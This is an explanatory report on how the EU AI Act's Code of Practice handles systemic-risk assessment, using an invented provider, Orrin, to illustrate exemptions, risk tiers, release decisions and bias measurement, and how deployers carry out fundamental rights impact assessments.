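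The second exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. For the risk in question, the provider must show that the new model creates no materially different scenario and scores no higher than the reference model on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from trivial differences. The provider must also show that no known difference in the new model's design, abilities, tools or safeguards could materially raise the risk.

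Suppose Orrin wants to skip outside testing by comparing Orrin 2 with Orrin 1. Both models score 71 percent on a multiple-choice quiz about rhetoric. But Orrin 2 can remember a user's earlier conversations and Orrin 1 could not, so the companion-app scenario is new and the models differ in a way that matters for manipulation. The exemption therefore fails on two of its three conditions, whatever the quiz scores. Providers who wrongly use the exemption will often do the same thing, relying on a benchmark that is easy to run instead of testing the ability that people are worried about.

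The exemption has a weakness even when a provider applies it honestly. A model released before the Code's publication can serve as a safe reference model without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as the provider knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. A provider might also compare each new model with the one just before it. If it dismissed five successive 3 percent increases in score as minor, the last model would score about 16 percent higher than the first. Appendix 2 calls for a wide safety margin to account for uncertainty, but it does not require the provider to keep comparing new models with the original. An assessor should trace the chain back to the last model that outsiders tested.

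### From test results to a risk estimate

Risk modelling connects the test results to the harm by setting out each event that would have to happen in between. For example, if tests show that a model is persuasive, the provider sets out what else would have to happen for the model to change the result of a referendum. The provider then estimates how probable the harm is and how severe it would be.

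For its referendum scenario, Orrin estimates a 40 percent chance that a capable group will attempt such a campaign within a year. It thinks half of such attempts would reach 400,000 opponents of the proposal if Orrin 2 had no safeguards. The yearly probability of a campaign reaching that many opponents without safeguards is therefore 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent.

To estimate severity, Orrin halves the 12-point effect from its study, because voters are less attentive to strangers online than paid volunteers are to a researcher. Six percent of 400,000 people is 24,000. Each person who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so the campaign could overturn a result decided by fewer than 48,000 votes.

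All of these inputs are debatable, and the 40 percent is little more than a guess. The Code would also have let Orrin call the risk "moderate" without giving any numbers. Numbers are still better, because someone who thinks 40 percent is too low can substitute a higher figure and recalculate the result. A label like "moderate" is hard to dispute unless the provider has said what would have made the risk "high". Poor estimates tend to be single words with no explanation, or precise figures with no range and no source.

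### Deciding what risk is acceptable

The provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk in the Framework and must justify them, since the Code does not specify how much risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, the criteria must include "tiers", which are measurable levels of risk defined at least partly by the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The provider also describes in general terms which safeguards each tier requires.

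Orrin's tiers use the difference from the control group in its persuasion study.

| Tier (invented figures) | Effect of one conversation | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 4 points | Train the model to refuse manipulative requests |
| 2 | 4 to under 15 points | Also detect and close coordinated accounts |
| 3 | 15 to under 30 points | Also verify the identity of bulk customers |
| 4 | 30 points or more | No release |

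The measured effect of 12 points puts Orrin 2 in tier 2. But the Code requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model's abilities, and safeguards that fail. With 1,000 people in each group, the true effect could be about 14.3 points because of sampling error alone. Orrin adds 3 points for better techniques that outsiders may discover after release. The total of 17.3 points puts the model in tier 3 a year and a half earlier than the company had forecast, so Orrin also has to revise its forecast.

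A provider can make this step meaningless by setting its tiers too high. If Orrin had required no safeguards below 30 points, it could have released a model three times as persuasive as a trained human without adding any. One sign that is fairly easy to find is that several generations of models improve sharply but never leave the lowest tier. Another is a threshold so close to the harm that the company has no time to prepare once a model reaches it. Vague tiers, such as "transformative persuasion", also fail, because the Code requires tiers to be measurable.

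A company that raises a threshold shortly after seeing its test results has probably done so to let the model pass. It must record the change and its reasons in the Framework's changelog, so the AI Office can compare the date of the change with the dates of the tests.

The provider must also decide whether the overall risk is acceptable. Several risks that each fall just below their limits can be unacceptable together, so a Framework that covers only individual risks does not fully meet the requirement.

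### Releasing the model or holding it back

A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it has not, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, it must hold back or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the risk identification, analysis and acceptance decision.

Besides its tiers, Orrin has set a limit of 5 percent on the yearly probability of a successful referendum campaign. It estimates that one attempt in five would succeed against the safeguards it had planned for tier 2. The yearly probability would then be 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 percent, so Orrin postpones the release. It adds identity checks for bulk customers and pays outside testers to attack the safeguards. The estimated success rate falls to one in twenty and the yearly probability to 2 percent. Orrin doubles this to 4 percent, in case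 the safeguards weaken over time, and releases the model.

Orrin has followed the procedure, but many citizens would not accept a 4 percent yearly chance that somebody uses a chatbot to swing a national vote. The Code only requires Orrin to explain why it considers that risk acceptable. The AI Office could find the explanation inadequate under Article 55, and its case would be strong if other providers had set a much lower limit.

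The choice of safeguards depends on how the company releases the model. Account monitoring works only while customers use the model on the company's servers. If Orrin published the model's parameters for anyone to download, users could remove its refusal training and run it where Orrin could not see them, and Orrin could not recall the copies. The 2 percent estimate would no longer apply. An assessment of a downloadable model fails if it relies on account monitoring.

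### The Model Report

The provider documents its assessment in a Safety and Security Model Report, which the AI Office must normally receive by the day of release. The report describes the model, the tests and their results, the safeguards and their limitations, and the plans for developing the model over the next six months. It also compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. For Orrin, these are 2 percent and 20 percent. If the provider claimed the "similarly safe or safer" exemption, it must justify that claim as well.

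The most useful part may be the list of conditions that would invalidate the provider's reasoning. Orrin might write that its conclusion holds only if no customer can open more than 50 accounts undetected and conversations stay under an hour. Anyone can check later whether these conditions still hold. A provider that writes only that "significant new information" would change its mind hasn't committed to anything that others can check.

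Nearly everything in the report comes from the provider, which has an interest in the outcome. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, makes the same criticism of the Act's most demanding duties and urges the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. The random transcripts and outside evaluations help, but they don't replace an authority that can repeat the tests itself.

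### Monitoring after release

A provider must monitor how its model behaves in use. It can collect user feedback, offer rewards for reporting flaws, search public forums for misuse, or analyse usage logs in ways that protect privacy. It must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

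Providers and the AI Office are still working out how to use this information. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a July 2026 meeting on how evidence from real-world use could inform systemic risk assessments. Monitoring is useful only if its findings could change the provider's conclusion. For example, Orrin could count abusive messages every week without learning anything about polite, persuasive fake accounts.

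The provider must update its report if it has reason to think its justification no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident, a near miss or a major change in how people use the model. If the provider deliberately changes the model in a way that triggers an update, it has to complete a new full assessment before releasing the change. It must also send an updated report for its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when nothing relevant about the model has changed.

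### How far the assessment looks beyond the model

The Code applies to models and not to the products that contain them, but a provider must still consider the systems that may be built with its model. Under Recital (b), the assessment should consider the reasonably foreseeable system architecture, the other software around the model, and the computing power available when the model runs. For testing, Appendix 3.2 requires the provider to match the expected context of use. This includes integrations that the provider is planning or considering, and those that it knows people already use with similar models unless it can rule out similar use of its own model.

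Orrin's 20-minute test conversations are therefore not enough. Companion apps with long-term memory already exist for competing models, so Orrin should have tested how persuasive its model is over weeks of contact with the same person. Suppose that four months after release, a customer launches such an app and attracts two million users. Orrin's report assumed conversations of under an hour, so Orrin must update the report and repeat the assessment, even though the model has not changed.

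How far this duty extends depends on what the provider knows or can foresee. This gives providers a reason not to ask their customers too many questions, because they may not have to test an integration they have never heard of. The monitoring duty counters this incentive by requiring providers to gather information about the model's effects. But a provider that sells access through its own servers can learn much more than one that publishes its model for download.

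Even a conscientious provider will consider types of product rather than individual customers. For example, the developer of a language model used in a credit-scoring tool can test the model with the kind of software that lenders use, but not with each bank's own lending rules.

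## Deciding whether a threat to fundamental rights counts as a systemic risk

While testing its new chatbot model, Orrin 2, the fictional company Orrin notices that the model recommends job applicants slightly less often when their names sound foreign. Orrin has to assess whether the model could help somebody build a biological weapon, whatever its early tests show. But it has to assess discrimination as a systemic risk only if it first concludes that discrimination meets the legal definition of one.

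Most of Orrin's later duties depend on that conclusion. If discrimination qualifies, Orrin must put it through the full assessment and hold the model back if the risk is unacceptable. If it does not qualify, the Code only requires Orrin to tell the AI Office how it searched for risks. *All figures for Orrin are again invented.*

### The fixed list and the search

Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, a risk enters the assessment either from the fixed list in Appendix 1.4 or through the provider's own search. The list contains the four specified systemic risks and has no category for rights. Harmful manipulation comes closest, since its definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, "including exploitation based on protected characteristics". A chatbot that talks members of a religious minority out of voting could fall under it. A model that discriminates when scoring CVs manipulates nobody, so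 that risk can enter only through the provider's own search.

The provider starts from Appendix 1.1 of the Code, which lists five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each type, the provider compiles risks that could be systemic, and it must draw on the appendix's examples. These include risks to non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression, and risks from child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent. A provider that never considered discrimination has therefore not followed the Code, even if it would have rejected the risk after considering it.

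The provider must also consider incidents involving similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel. The AI Office can therefore influence the search somewhat without changing the Code. If the Office published evidence that chatbots discriminate in hiring, every signatory would have to consider that evidence in its next search.

Next the provider analyses each candidate. Appendix 1.2.1 sets out three "essential characteristics" taken from the Act's definition of systemic risk:

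- the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities;
- it has a significant impact on the Union market;
- that impact can spread at scale across the value chain.

Appendix 1.2.2 adds six "contributing characteristics", such as growing with the model's reach, developing quickly or being hard to reverse. The Code does not specify how many of these a risk needs or how much weight they carry. A risk that lacks an essential characteristic does not count as systemic, however many contributing ones it has.

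Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk and mentions rights several times. The propensities it lists, which are things a model tends to do, include "discriminatory bias". The capabilities include those that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". But a source only might give rise to a systemic risk, so Orrin cannot settle the question by finding bias in the appendix.

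### The dispute over the drafts

The Code's treatment of rights changed several times during drafting. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) reports that the first draft had a single list of six systemic risks, while the second split the risks into two classes and put fundamental rights among "additional risks for consideration". In February 2025, Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained to a parliamentary committee that the second draft lacked mandatory assessments for fundamental rights, according to WKO's *AIG Newsletter 24 February 2025* (2025).

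The third draft, in March 2025, kept the split and became notorious for making rights risks optional, although on a strict reading it did not quite do so. Signatories had to select any other systemic risk that they could reasonably foresee and that was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But the drafters called these "other types of risks for potential consideration" in the heading, and their notes described additional risks that providers "may choose to assess". A company could have cited this wording to justify skipping them.

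The drafters explained their choices in notes to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Their main reason was legal. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to high-impact capabilities, so they limited the compulsory list to risks that were clearly specific to those capabilities. They stressed that some of the risks they left out were serious, but thought other rules dealt with them better, naming the AI Act's own rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates dominant platforms. They also wanted a process that companies could carry out and that left room to add risks later.

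Two more of their reasons appear in *Civil society's urgent warning*, an open letter in which groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute and 5Rights answer them. One is that many companies already had safety frameworks of this kind, so building on those made compliance easier. The other is that harm to rights tends to show up more clearly in a finished product than in a model. The second reason has some force, because a developer can test whether its model explains how to make a nerve agent without knowing who will use it, but discrimination in lending depends partly on each bank's rules and applicants.

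Industry's case was mostly about cost. Torchio and Goodger describe the worry that an overly broad definition would burden developers and delay even low-risk models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) adds that risks to rights bring more uncertainty and make a provider's costs harder to calculate. That seems right, since a thorough search for these risks would cover dozens of rights in 24 official languages, and it is hard to say when it is finished. Tech Policy Press reports that one participant in an off-the-record discussion wanted fewer requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovations.

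Unlike some other companies, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, did not favour concentrating on a few listed risks. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, it warned that risks "more grounded in recent evidence" would get too few resources.

The drafters also faced political pressure. Companies repeatedly threatened not to sign, and Torchio and Goodger report that US officials tried to influence the discussions. Benifei told Fortune (2025) that the political climate may have contributed to the weaker draft. Such pressure may explain why the drafters found some arguments attractive, but it does not show that the arguments were wrong.

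The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, responded to the drafters in detail in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). CDT bases its case partly on other provisions of the Act, which require providers to report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and allow the Commission to replace technical standards that neglect those rights. CDT argues that it would be odd if the Code could neglect them too.

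CDT's reply to the argument about other laws is stronger. The DSA requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the DMA requires no rights assessment. How the GDPR applies to a model must be settled case by case. Under the AI Act itself, many products built on a powerful model are not high-risk, and most private companies do not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

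A software firm can often remove names from CVs before the underlying model processes them, or buy a different model. CDT therefore goes too far when it argues that the risk management duty in Article 9 does not cover any risk that comes from the model, because the firm cannot redesign it. The argument is much stronger for products outside the high-risk list. If a general chatbot steers women towards lower-paid careers, probably nobody downstream has a duty under the Act to assess that.

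The politicians who had negotiated the Act wrote to the responsible Commissioner on 25 March 2025. They included Benifei and Carme Artigas, who had led the negotiations for the Council (Eunews, 2025). They wrote that making rights assessments voluntary "was never the intention" of the deal. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they argued that a model's capability or reach determines whether the rules cover it. They also argued that the provider of a covered model must assess any systemic risk it poses, and that the risks need no further narrowing "on severity or significance".

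This argument is incomplete because, even if the risk's significance follows automatically from the model's classification, the Act's definition still requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of advanced models. A letter written after the law's adoption about what negotiators meant also carries much less weight than the words they agreed on.

The final text of July 2025 no longer divides risks into "selected" and "other". The table compares this text with the draft that caused the dispute.

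| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Place of fundamental rights | Among "other types of risks for potential consideration" | One of five types of risk that every search must cover |
| Condition for assessing a rights risk further | Foreseeable, and specific to high-impact capabilities | All three essential characteristics, including the same specificity |
| Risk tiers for a rights risk | Optional | Required unless tiers are unsuitable |
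| Capabilities that could seriously infringe rights | Absent from the list of sources | On the list of sources |
| Growth of the risk with the model's reach | Absent from the characteristics of systemic risk | A contributing characteristic |

Reactions to the final text differed. In its *GPAI Code of Practice*, ALLAI, which took part in the drafting, welcomes the Code's decision to stop treating rights as secondary. Benifei and his colleague Michael McNamara called the result a "compromise" and a first level of protection, according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*. Torchio and Goodger, who want a later version to add discrimination, write that the final version makes no distinction between systemic risks. That description is too generous to the Code, which still makes four of them compulsory. Hacker and colleagues think the Code still sidelines rights and doubt that providers will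 consider them in practice.

The final text mainly improved the procedure. Providers now have to look for risks to fundamental rights and explain how they did so, but the test for whether such a risk counts as systemic is about as hard to meet as before. The drafters still supported that test. In a statement published with the final text and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the Commission to apply the duties only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

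### Three readings of "specific"

Hacker and colleagues distinguish three ways to read the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. These readings lead to very different conclusions about Orrin's biased CV recommendations.

On the narrowest reading, a risk is systemic only if the whole category of risk is new with the most advanced models. Almost no risk would qualify, because older models can already discriminate, spread disinformation and help with cyberattacks. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this reading, since it would exclude cyber offence, which the Code requires providers to assess.

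On a middle reading, a familiar danger counts as systemic if the level of risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones. For example, a new model might give a would-be poisoner much more help than an old one. This reading fits the Act's definition of risk as probability combined with severity, and Recital 110, which describes systemic risks as increasing with capabilities. The drawback is that it excludes even very high risks if less advanced models pose them equally. Discrimination that harms many people would not count if old and new models discriminate equally badly.

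Under the broadest reading, a risk need only arise from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models share them, so producing text would be enough. Hacker and colleagues would like this to be the law but concede that it probably is not. The Act links high-impact capabilities to benchmark results and training compute, which makes little sense if ordinary text generation counts. They also read the Commission's guidelines as limiting high-impact capabilities to those that set the most advanced models apart.

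| Reading | Help with biological weapons | Biased CV recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| The category of risk exists only in the most advanced models | Fails if older models give any help | Fails |
| The level of risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models | Passes if new models help much more | Depends on the evidence |
| The risk comes from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if others share them | Passes | Passes |

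A careful provider should use the middle reading, since it has the best legal support and does not decide the question before anyone has looked at the evidence. This reading still requires a baseline model to compare with the new one, and the Code does not specify which to use. Orrin could choose its own previous model, a typical model from two years ago, or the best model below the frontier. A provider that wanted to avoid a finding of systemic risk could choose a baseline nearly as biased as the new model.

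The comparison also changes with time. Suppose Orrin 2 poses a systemic risk at release because it is far more dangerous than ordinary models. Two years later, ordinary models are just as dangerous. Orrin 2 still harms as many people, but the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem".

The specificity condition can exclude severe harms, as their example of sexualised images shows. Image models well behind the frontier can already produce fake nude pictures of real people. The Code names this harm among the risks that providers must consider, but on the middle reading, a frontier provider could reject it as a systemic risk unless its model made such images markedly easier to produce, more convincing or more widespread.

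A provider should assess each threat to privacy separately, because some may count as systemic risks and others may not. If only the newest models can reliably work out a person's address from scattered posts, that threat easily qualifies. The case is much weaker for a model that occasionally repeats a phone number from its training data, as older models also do.

### Whether bias grows with capability

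On the middle reading, Orrin needs to know whether more capable models are more biased. Hacker and colleagues reviewed the research and found mixed results.

Some evidence favours the newer models. Work by Anthropic suggests that training on feedback from people or other AI systems can reduce certain explicit biases in larger models. Explicit bias is prejudice that appears openly in a model's answers, such as agreement that one ethnic group makes worse managers. Developers can find it by asking the model questions, and they have good reason to train it away.

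Implicit bias appears when a model treats groups differently but its output doesn't state this. Hacker and colleagues report that it seems to increase with model size in the Llama and OpenAI GPT families. CDT cites a similar result that larger models understood African American English better but could be more prejudiced against people who used it. A large 2024 comparison found that bias depended heavily on the model and the context, and that larger models were not necessarily fairer.

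"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) suggests that larger models absorb more of society's prejudices because they learn from more text. This is plausible, but it matters less now that developers do so much training after pre-training.

Orrin can't learn much about Orrin 2 from these studies, because they mostly tested models that are now several generations old. They also compared models by size, whereas the legal question is about capability, and a small recent model can easily outperform a large old one. The research is more useful for designing the test. A provider that measures only explicit bias will probably find that its model has improved, and could wrongly conclude that discrimination has become less of a risk.

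Orrin therefore runs each of 10,000 CVs through Orrin 2 twice, once with a native-sounding name and once with a foreign-sounding one. The model recommends 350 applicants only under the native-sounding name and 150 only under the foreign-sounding one, a gap of 200, or 2 in every 100 applicants. Its predecessor, Orrin 1, had a gap of 3 in 100, so Orrin 2 is less biased per decision.

### Counting the people affected

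Hacker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk. Their main reason is that companies use the most advanced models for more kinds of work and trust them more, so each bias affects more people.

This changes the result for Orrin. Suppose employers used Orrin 1 to screen a million applicants with foreign-sounding names a year, and will use Orrin 2 to screen 20 million. Orrin 1 caused 3 in 100 of these applicants to lose a recommendation, or 30,000 people a year. Orrin 2 is fairer, at 2 in 100, but it will cause 400,000 people a year to lose one, more than 13 times as many.

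Counting the total is well supported. The Act's definition refers to reach, and severity naturally includes the number of victims. Under Recital (g) of the Code, on the precautionary principle, signatories are to extrapolate from current adoption rates when they identify systemic risks.

But wide use alone cannot satisfy the specificity condition, because a cheap, mediocre model could also have 20 million users. The additional harm comes from Orrin 2's capabilities if employers chose it because it can conduct a whole job interview, which older models did badly, but from its price if they chose it because Orrin halved the price. Hacker and colleagues do not separate these cases, so their conclusion is less secure than they suggest. They also cite the Code's mention of discrimination in Appendices 1.1 and 1.3.2 as support, although those appendices only list risks and sources of risk to consider.

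Orrin surveys its customers and finds that most of the growth comes from automated interviews, so it can reasonably conclude that the risk is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. A company with the same bias figures but a different reason for its growth could reasonably conclude the opposite.

### Impact on the Union market and spread

A systemic risk must also have a significant impact on the "Union market". One could read this in purely economic terms, since the EU adopted the AI Act largely under its power to harmonise the internal market (Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union), and much of the Act resembles product safety law.

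Under the economic reading, the mass spread of fake nude images could ruin thousands of lives and still not count as a systemic risk, because it might barely affect trade. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading in which the Union market includes the legal and constitutional rules that shape it, including fundamental rights. They point out that the Act aims to protect those rights and regulates many uses that are hardly commercial, such as policing. Article 3(65) also refers to an impact on the market "due to" negative effects on rights.

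The AI Act's definition of systemic risk expressly mentions fundamental rights but also mentions the market separately, so the wording does not settle whether a threat to rights counts without an effect on the market. The broader reading, under which it does count, is more convincing, because the express mention of rights would add very little if a market effect were always required.

Discrimination is one of the few rights risks for which the choice of reading hardly matters, because a provider can describe its effects as economic losses. When employers turn away good candidates, workers end up in jobs that suit them less well, and when lenders reject creditworthy people, whole groups have less access to capital. Threats to free expression or private life are much harder to describe as economic losses, so a provider that adopts the economic reading should explain how it treated those rights.

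The last essential characteristic, spread across the value chain, is usually easy to meet for a popular model. If 300 software firms build recruitment tools on Orrin 2, its bias toward native names can affect all their products. Some firms will remove names or correct the scores, so Orrin should check a sample of real products. It finds that most pass the full CV to the model, and therefore records discrimination in recruitment as a systemic risk.

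### Setting a limit for a tendency

Orrin must now decide how much discrimination would be unacceptable. The Code's normal method is to define tiers based at least partly on the model's capabilities. This works badly for bias, although it works for weapons, where the danger rises as the model becomes more capable.

Almost any competent model can discriminate if somebody tells it to, so testing its full ability to discriminate reveals very little. The problem in recruitment is what Orrin 2 does when an ordinary employer asks it for a fair recommendation. The model may also become less biased as it becomes more capable, so a scale based on capability could put the fairer model in the more dangerous tier.

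Measure 4.1(1)(b) allows "other appropriate systemic risk acceptance criteria" where tiers are unsuitable and the risk is not one of the four specified risks. A useful criterion for Orrin would set a limit on the measured gap and state which groups and languages the limit covers and what happens if the model exceeds it. For example, Orrin might hold back the model if the gap could exceed half a point for any tested group, after allowing for sampling error. The measured gap is 2 points, plus or minus about 0.4, so Orrin 2 clearly fails this criterion. Orrin then has to retrain the model or add other safeguards, and assess the risk again.

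A promise to "monitor bias and take appropriate action" would be a poor criterion because no result would clearly breach it, so it could never stop a release.

ALLAI objects to letting providers decide which systemic risks are acceptable. The objection is especially strong for discrimination, which EU law prohibits in any amount. But no finite test can prove that a gap is exactly zero. Orrin can defend half a point as the limit of what its test can reliably detect, but not as an amount of discrimination that the law permits. It should keep trying to reduce the gap below that limit.

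The duties to forecast higher levels of risk and to plan safeguards for each level apply only to risks with tiers, so using other criteria also spares the provider some work. This gives providers a mild incentive to declare that tiers do not suit a rights risk, and the AI Office should ask them why. Tiers might work well for a threat such as identifying anonymous people, which depends on what the model can do.

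### What companies do in practice

Before the Code was finalised, most leading developers left rights out of their frontier safety frameworks. *Civil society's urgent warning* examined the frameworks that the Code's drafters had cited, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cohere, Amazon and xAI. It found that only one framework aimed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. Google's and Meta's frameworks omitted bias and discrimination.

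The letter's signatories were campaigning for a broader Code and did not name the exception. More importantly, those frameworks date from early 2025 or before, so they show where companies started but not whether a company that has signed the final Code now treats any rights risk as systemic. ALLAI observes that the Code largely formalised existing practice, including Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. Companies therefore already had methods for the dangers those frameworks covered, but would often have had to design an assessment of discrimination as a systemic risk from scratch.

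Readers can easily mistake a bias test for a systemic risk assessment. A provider may publish bias scores in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and limitations, without having decided that a bad score would stop the release. The table shows how to interpret what providers publish.

| What the provider has published | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| Bias or privacy scores, with no limit attached | The provider tested for the problem but has not shown that it treated it as a systemic risk |
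| A list of rights risks it considered, with reasons for rejecting each | The provider carried out the search, and others can challenge its reasons |
| A rights risk with scenarios, an acceptance criterion and test results | The provider treats that risk as systemic |
| Only the four specified risks | Nothing certain, because the provider may have left its search out of the published version |

The last row matters because, as ALLAI notes, companies may publish redacted documents or only high-level summaries. Outside evaluators are also unlikely to discover a missing risk. CDT complained that under the third draft evaluators had to examine only the risks the provider had selected, and the final Code still requires outside evaluation only for risks the provider has identified. The AI Office receives the full Model Report, which describes how the provider searched for risks, so it is in the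 best position to notice that a provider dismissed discrimination without testing for it.

Having to report an incident may sometimes force a signatory to reconsider a rights risk it rejected. Even a signatory that has rejected every rights risk must report a serious violation of fundamental rights within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. It must then take the incident into account when it next looks for systemic risks, which will make the same risk harder to reject again.

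## How a deployer carries out a fundamental rights impact assessment

A bank that scores loan applicants with AI has to assess discrimination even if the developer of the underlying model decided that it was not a systemic risk. Article 27 of the AI Act lists what the bank's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) must contain and sets rules on timing and notification. It has no method for judging how serious a threat to a right is, so the bank has to find one elsewhere. *All figures for the bank are invented.*

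### The six elements

Article 27(1) requires six pieces of information. The table shows what the bank might write for each, next to an answer with too little detail to be useful.

| Element | A useful answer | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The process in which the deployer will use the system | A loan officer sees the score with the application, then approves or refuses the loan | "The tool supports lending" |
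| (b) The period and frequency of use | Three years from March 2028, about 770 applications a week | "Ongoing" |
| (c) The people and groups likely to be affected | 40,000 applicants a year, 5,000 of them born outside the EU, and spouses who share their accounts | "Customers" |
| (d) The specific risks of harm to them, considering the provider's information | The tool may wrongly refuse applicants born outside the EU more often than others | "Possible bias" |
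| (e) How human oversight will work, following the provider's instructions | Named officers can override any score and have 20 minutes for difficult files | "A human is in the loop" |
| (f) What the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including governance and complaints | Who can suspend the tool, at what error rate, and how a refused applicant gets a new decision | "We will follow the law" |

The descriptive elements at the top of the list need more care than they usually get. If the bank writes only "customers" under (c), it will probably not notice that the tool reads joint accounts and so uses the spending of a spouse who did not apply.

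None of the six elements mentions general-purpose models. Information about one fits most naturally under (d), because the bank must consider what the software firm has told it about the tool, which may include something about the model inside it. How much the bank can expect to learn this way depends on the Act's rules on information.

A bank could complete all six elements without preventing any harm. Element (f) covers what happens after a risk has materialised, and nothing in the list expressly requires the bank to reduce the risk first. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI*, the European Parliament's longer version of June 2023 would have required detailed mitigation plans and an account of the specific harm to marginalised people. A bank that accurately describes a discriminatory tool has arguably complied with Article 27, but using the tool would still break discrimination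 law.

### First use, reuse, updates and notification

The duty applies to the first use of the system, so the bank must finish its FRIA before the tool scores its first real applicant. But the bank should do a first round before it signs a contract with the software firm, because once it has signed and trained its staff, it has little leverage to make the firm change anything. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights wrote mainly for public authorities, also says that a FRIA must inform the decision to deploy and should not justify that decision afterwards.

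Article 27(2), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lets a deployer rely "in similar cases" on an earlier FRIA or on an impact assessment by the provider. The Act does not define a similar case. Two towns of the same size that use the same tool for the same benefit could probably share most of the assessment. A bank that starts using its tool in another country has a weaker argument for reusing its earlier assessment, since the applicants and the credit records are different.

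Relying on the provider's assessment is riskier. The software firm may have tested its tool thoroughly, and the bank can reuse those results under (d). But the firm does not know how the bank's loan officers work or how the bank handles complaints, and it wants to sell the tool. If a FRIA consists largely of text from the firm's marketing material, an authority should ask who at the bank checked it.

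After the first use, the deployer must update the information if it considers that any of the six elements has changed. Because this is the deployer's judgement, the bank should write down in advance what would count as a change. Extending the tool from car loans to mortgages would clearly count. A new language model inside the tool would also count, but the bank would need the software firm to tell it about the new model.

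After finishing the assessment, the bank must notify the market surveillance authority, which for a bank is normally the national financial supervisor, and submit the completed official template. The bank does not have to get the authority's approval or wait for a reply. A deployer may be excused from notifying if the authority has let it use a system before the usual product checks were complete because of an urgent need, such as public security.

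### The Commission's draft template

The European Commission published a draft of that template on 16 November 2026, and anyone can comment on it until 15 January 2027. The AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The draft follows the order of Article 27(1) and breaks the six elements into questions. A draft explanatory notice covers who has to carry out a FRIA, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations. The Commission plans to turn the final version into an online form.

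In practice, deployers will have to use the template, although Article 27(5) describes it as a way to "facilitate" compliance. Article 27(3) requires them to send in the completed form, and the Commission confirms that they will need to use it. A bank can assess its tool with any method, but it has to transfer the results to this template.

The AI Office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the draft on one of their own systems. If too many apply, it may select a balanced mix of sectors, sizes and member states. The trial should show whether people understand the questions. It will be less useful for testing whether the template reveals problems that a deployer would rather not see, since organisations that want to hide problems are unlikely to volunteer.

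ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, had asked for meaningful public consultation on the template and for guidance on how to conduct a FRIA. The consultation meets the first request at least formally. The second is harder to meet with a questionnaire, because deployers may have to state whether a right is at risk without guidance on how to determine this.

MediaLaws' *Pre-deployment Questionnaire* (2025) offers examples of more specific questions a form could ask about tools built on general-purpose models. It asks whether the system has a generative AI component, whether that component presents systemic risks as the AI Act defines them, and which factors led to that conclusion. The first question is useful, but most banks could not answer the one about systemic risks from their own knowledge, because they cannot measure a model's capabilities. A bank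 can check whether the model is on the list of systemic-risk models that the Act requires the Commission to publish. It can then ask a question closer to its own work, such as whether the tool gives the same applicant the same score twice.

### Mantelero's method

Mantelero has developed the most detailed method for the part of the assessment that Article 27 leaves open. The assessor plans and scopes the work, analyses the risk to each right, then chooses measures to reduce that risk and rates it again.

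Scoping means describing the system and its setting, then identifying whose rights it could affect and which ones. Assessors tend to miss rights that have no obvious link to data. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note for EU-funded researchers, has 17 pages of examples to help with this. For instance, an educational robot that talks to children can affect freedom of thought and religion and the rights of the child, as well as privacy. The note is not official EU guidance, but Mantelero designed it to match the AI Act.

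The assessor next rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right. Likelihood combines the probability of the harm with exposure, the share of the relevant people it could affect. Severity combines the gravity of the harm with the effort a victim would need to overcome it. The assessor assigns each factor one of four levels, from low to very high, and uses a table to combine each pair of levels into a rating.

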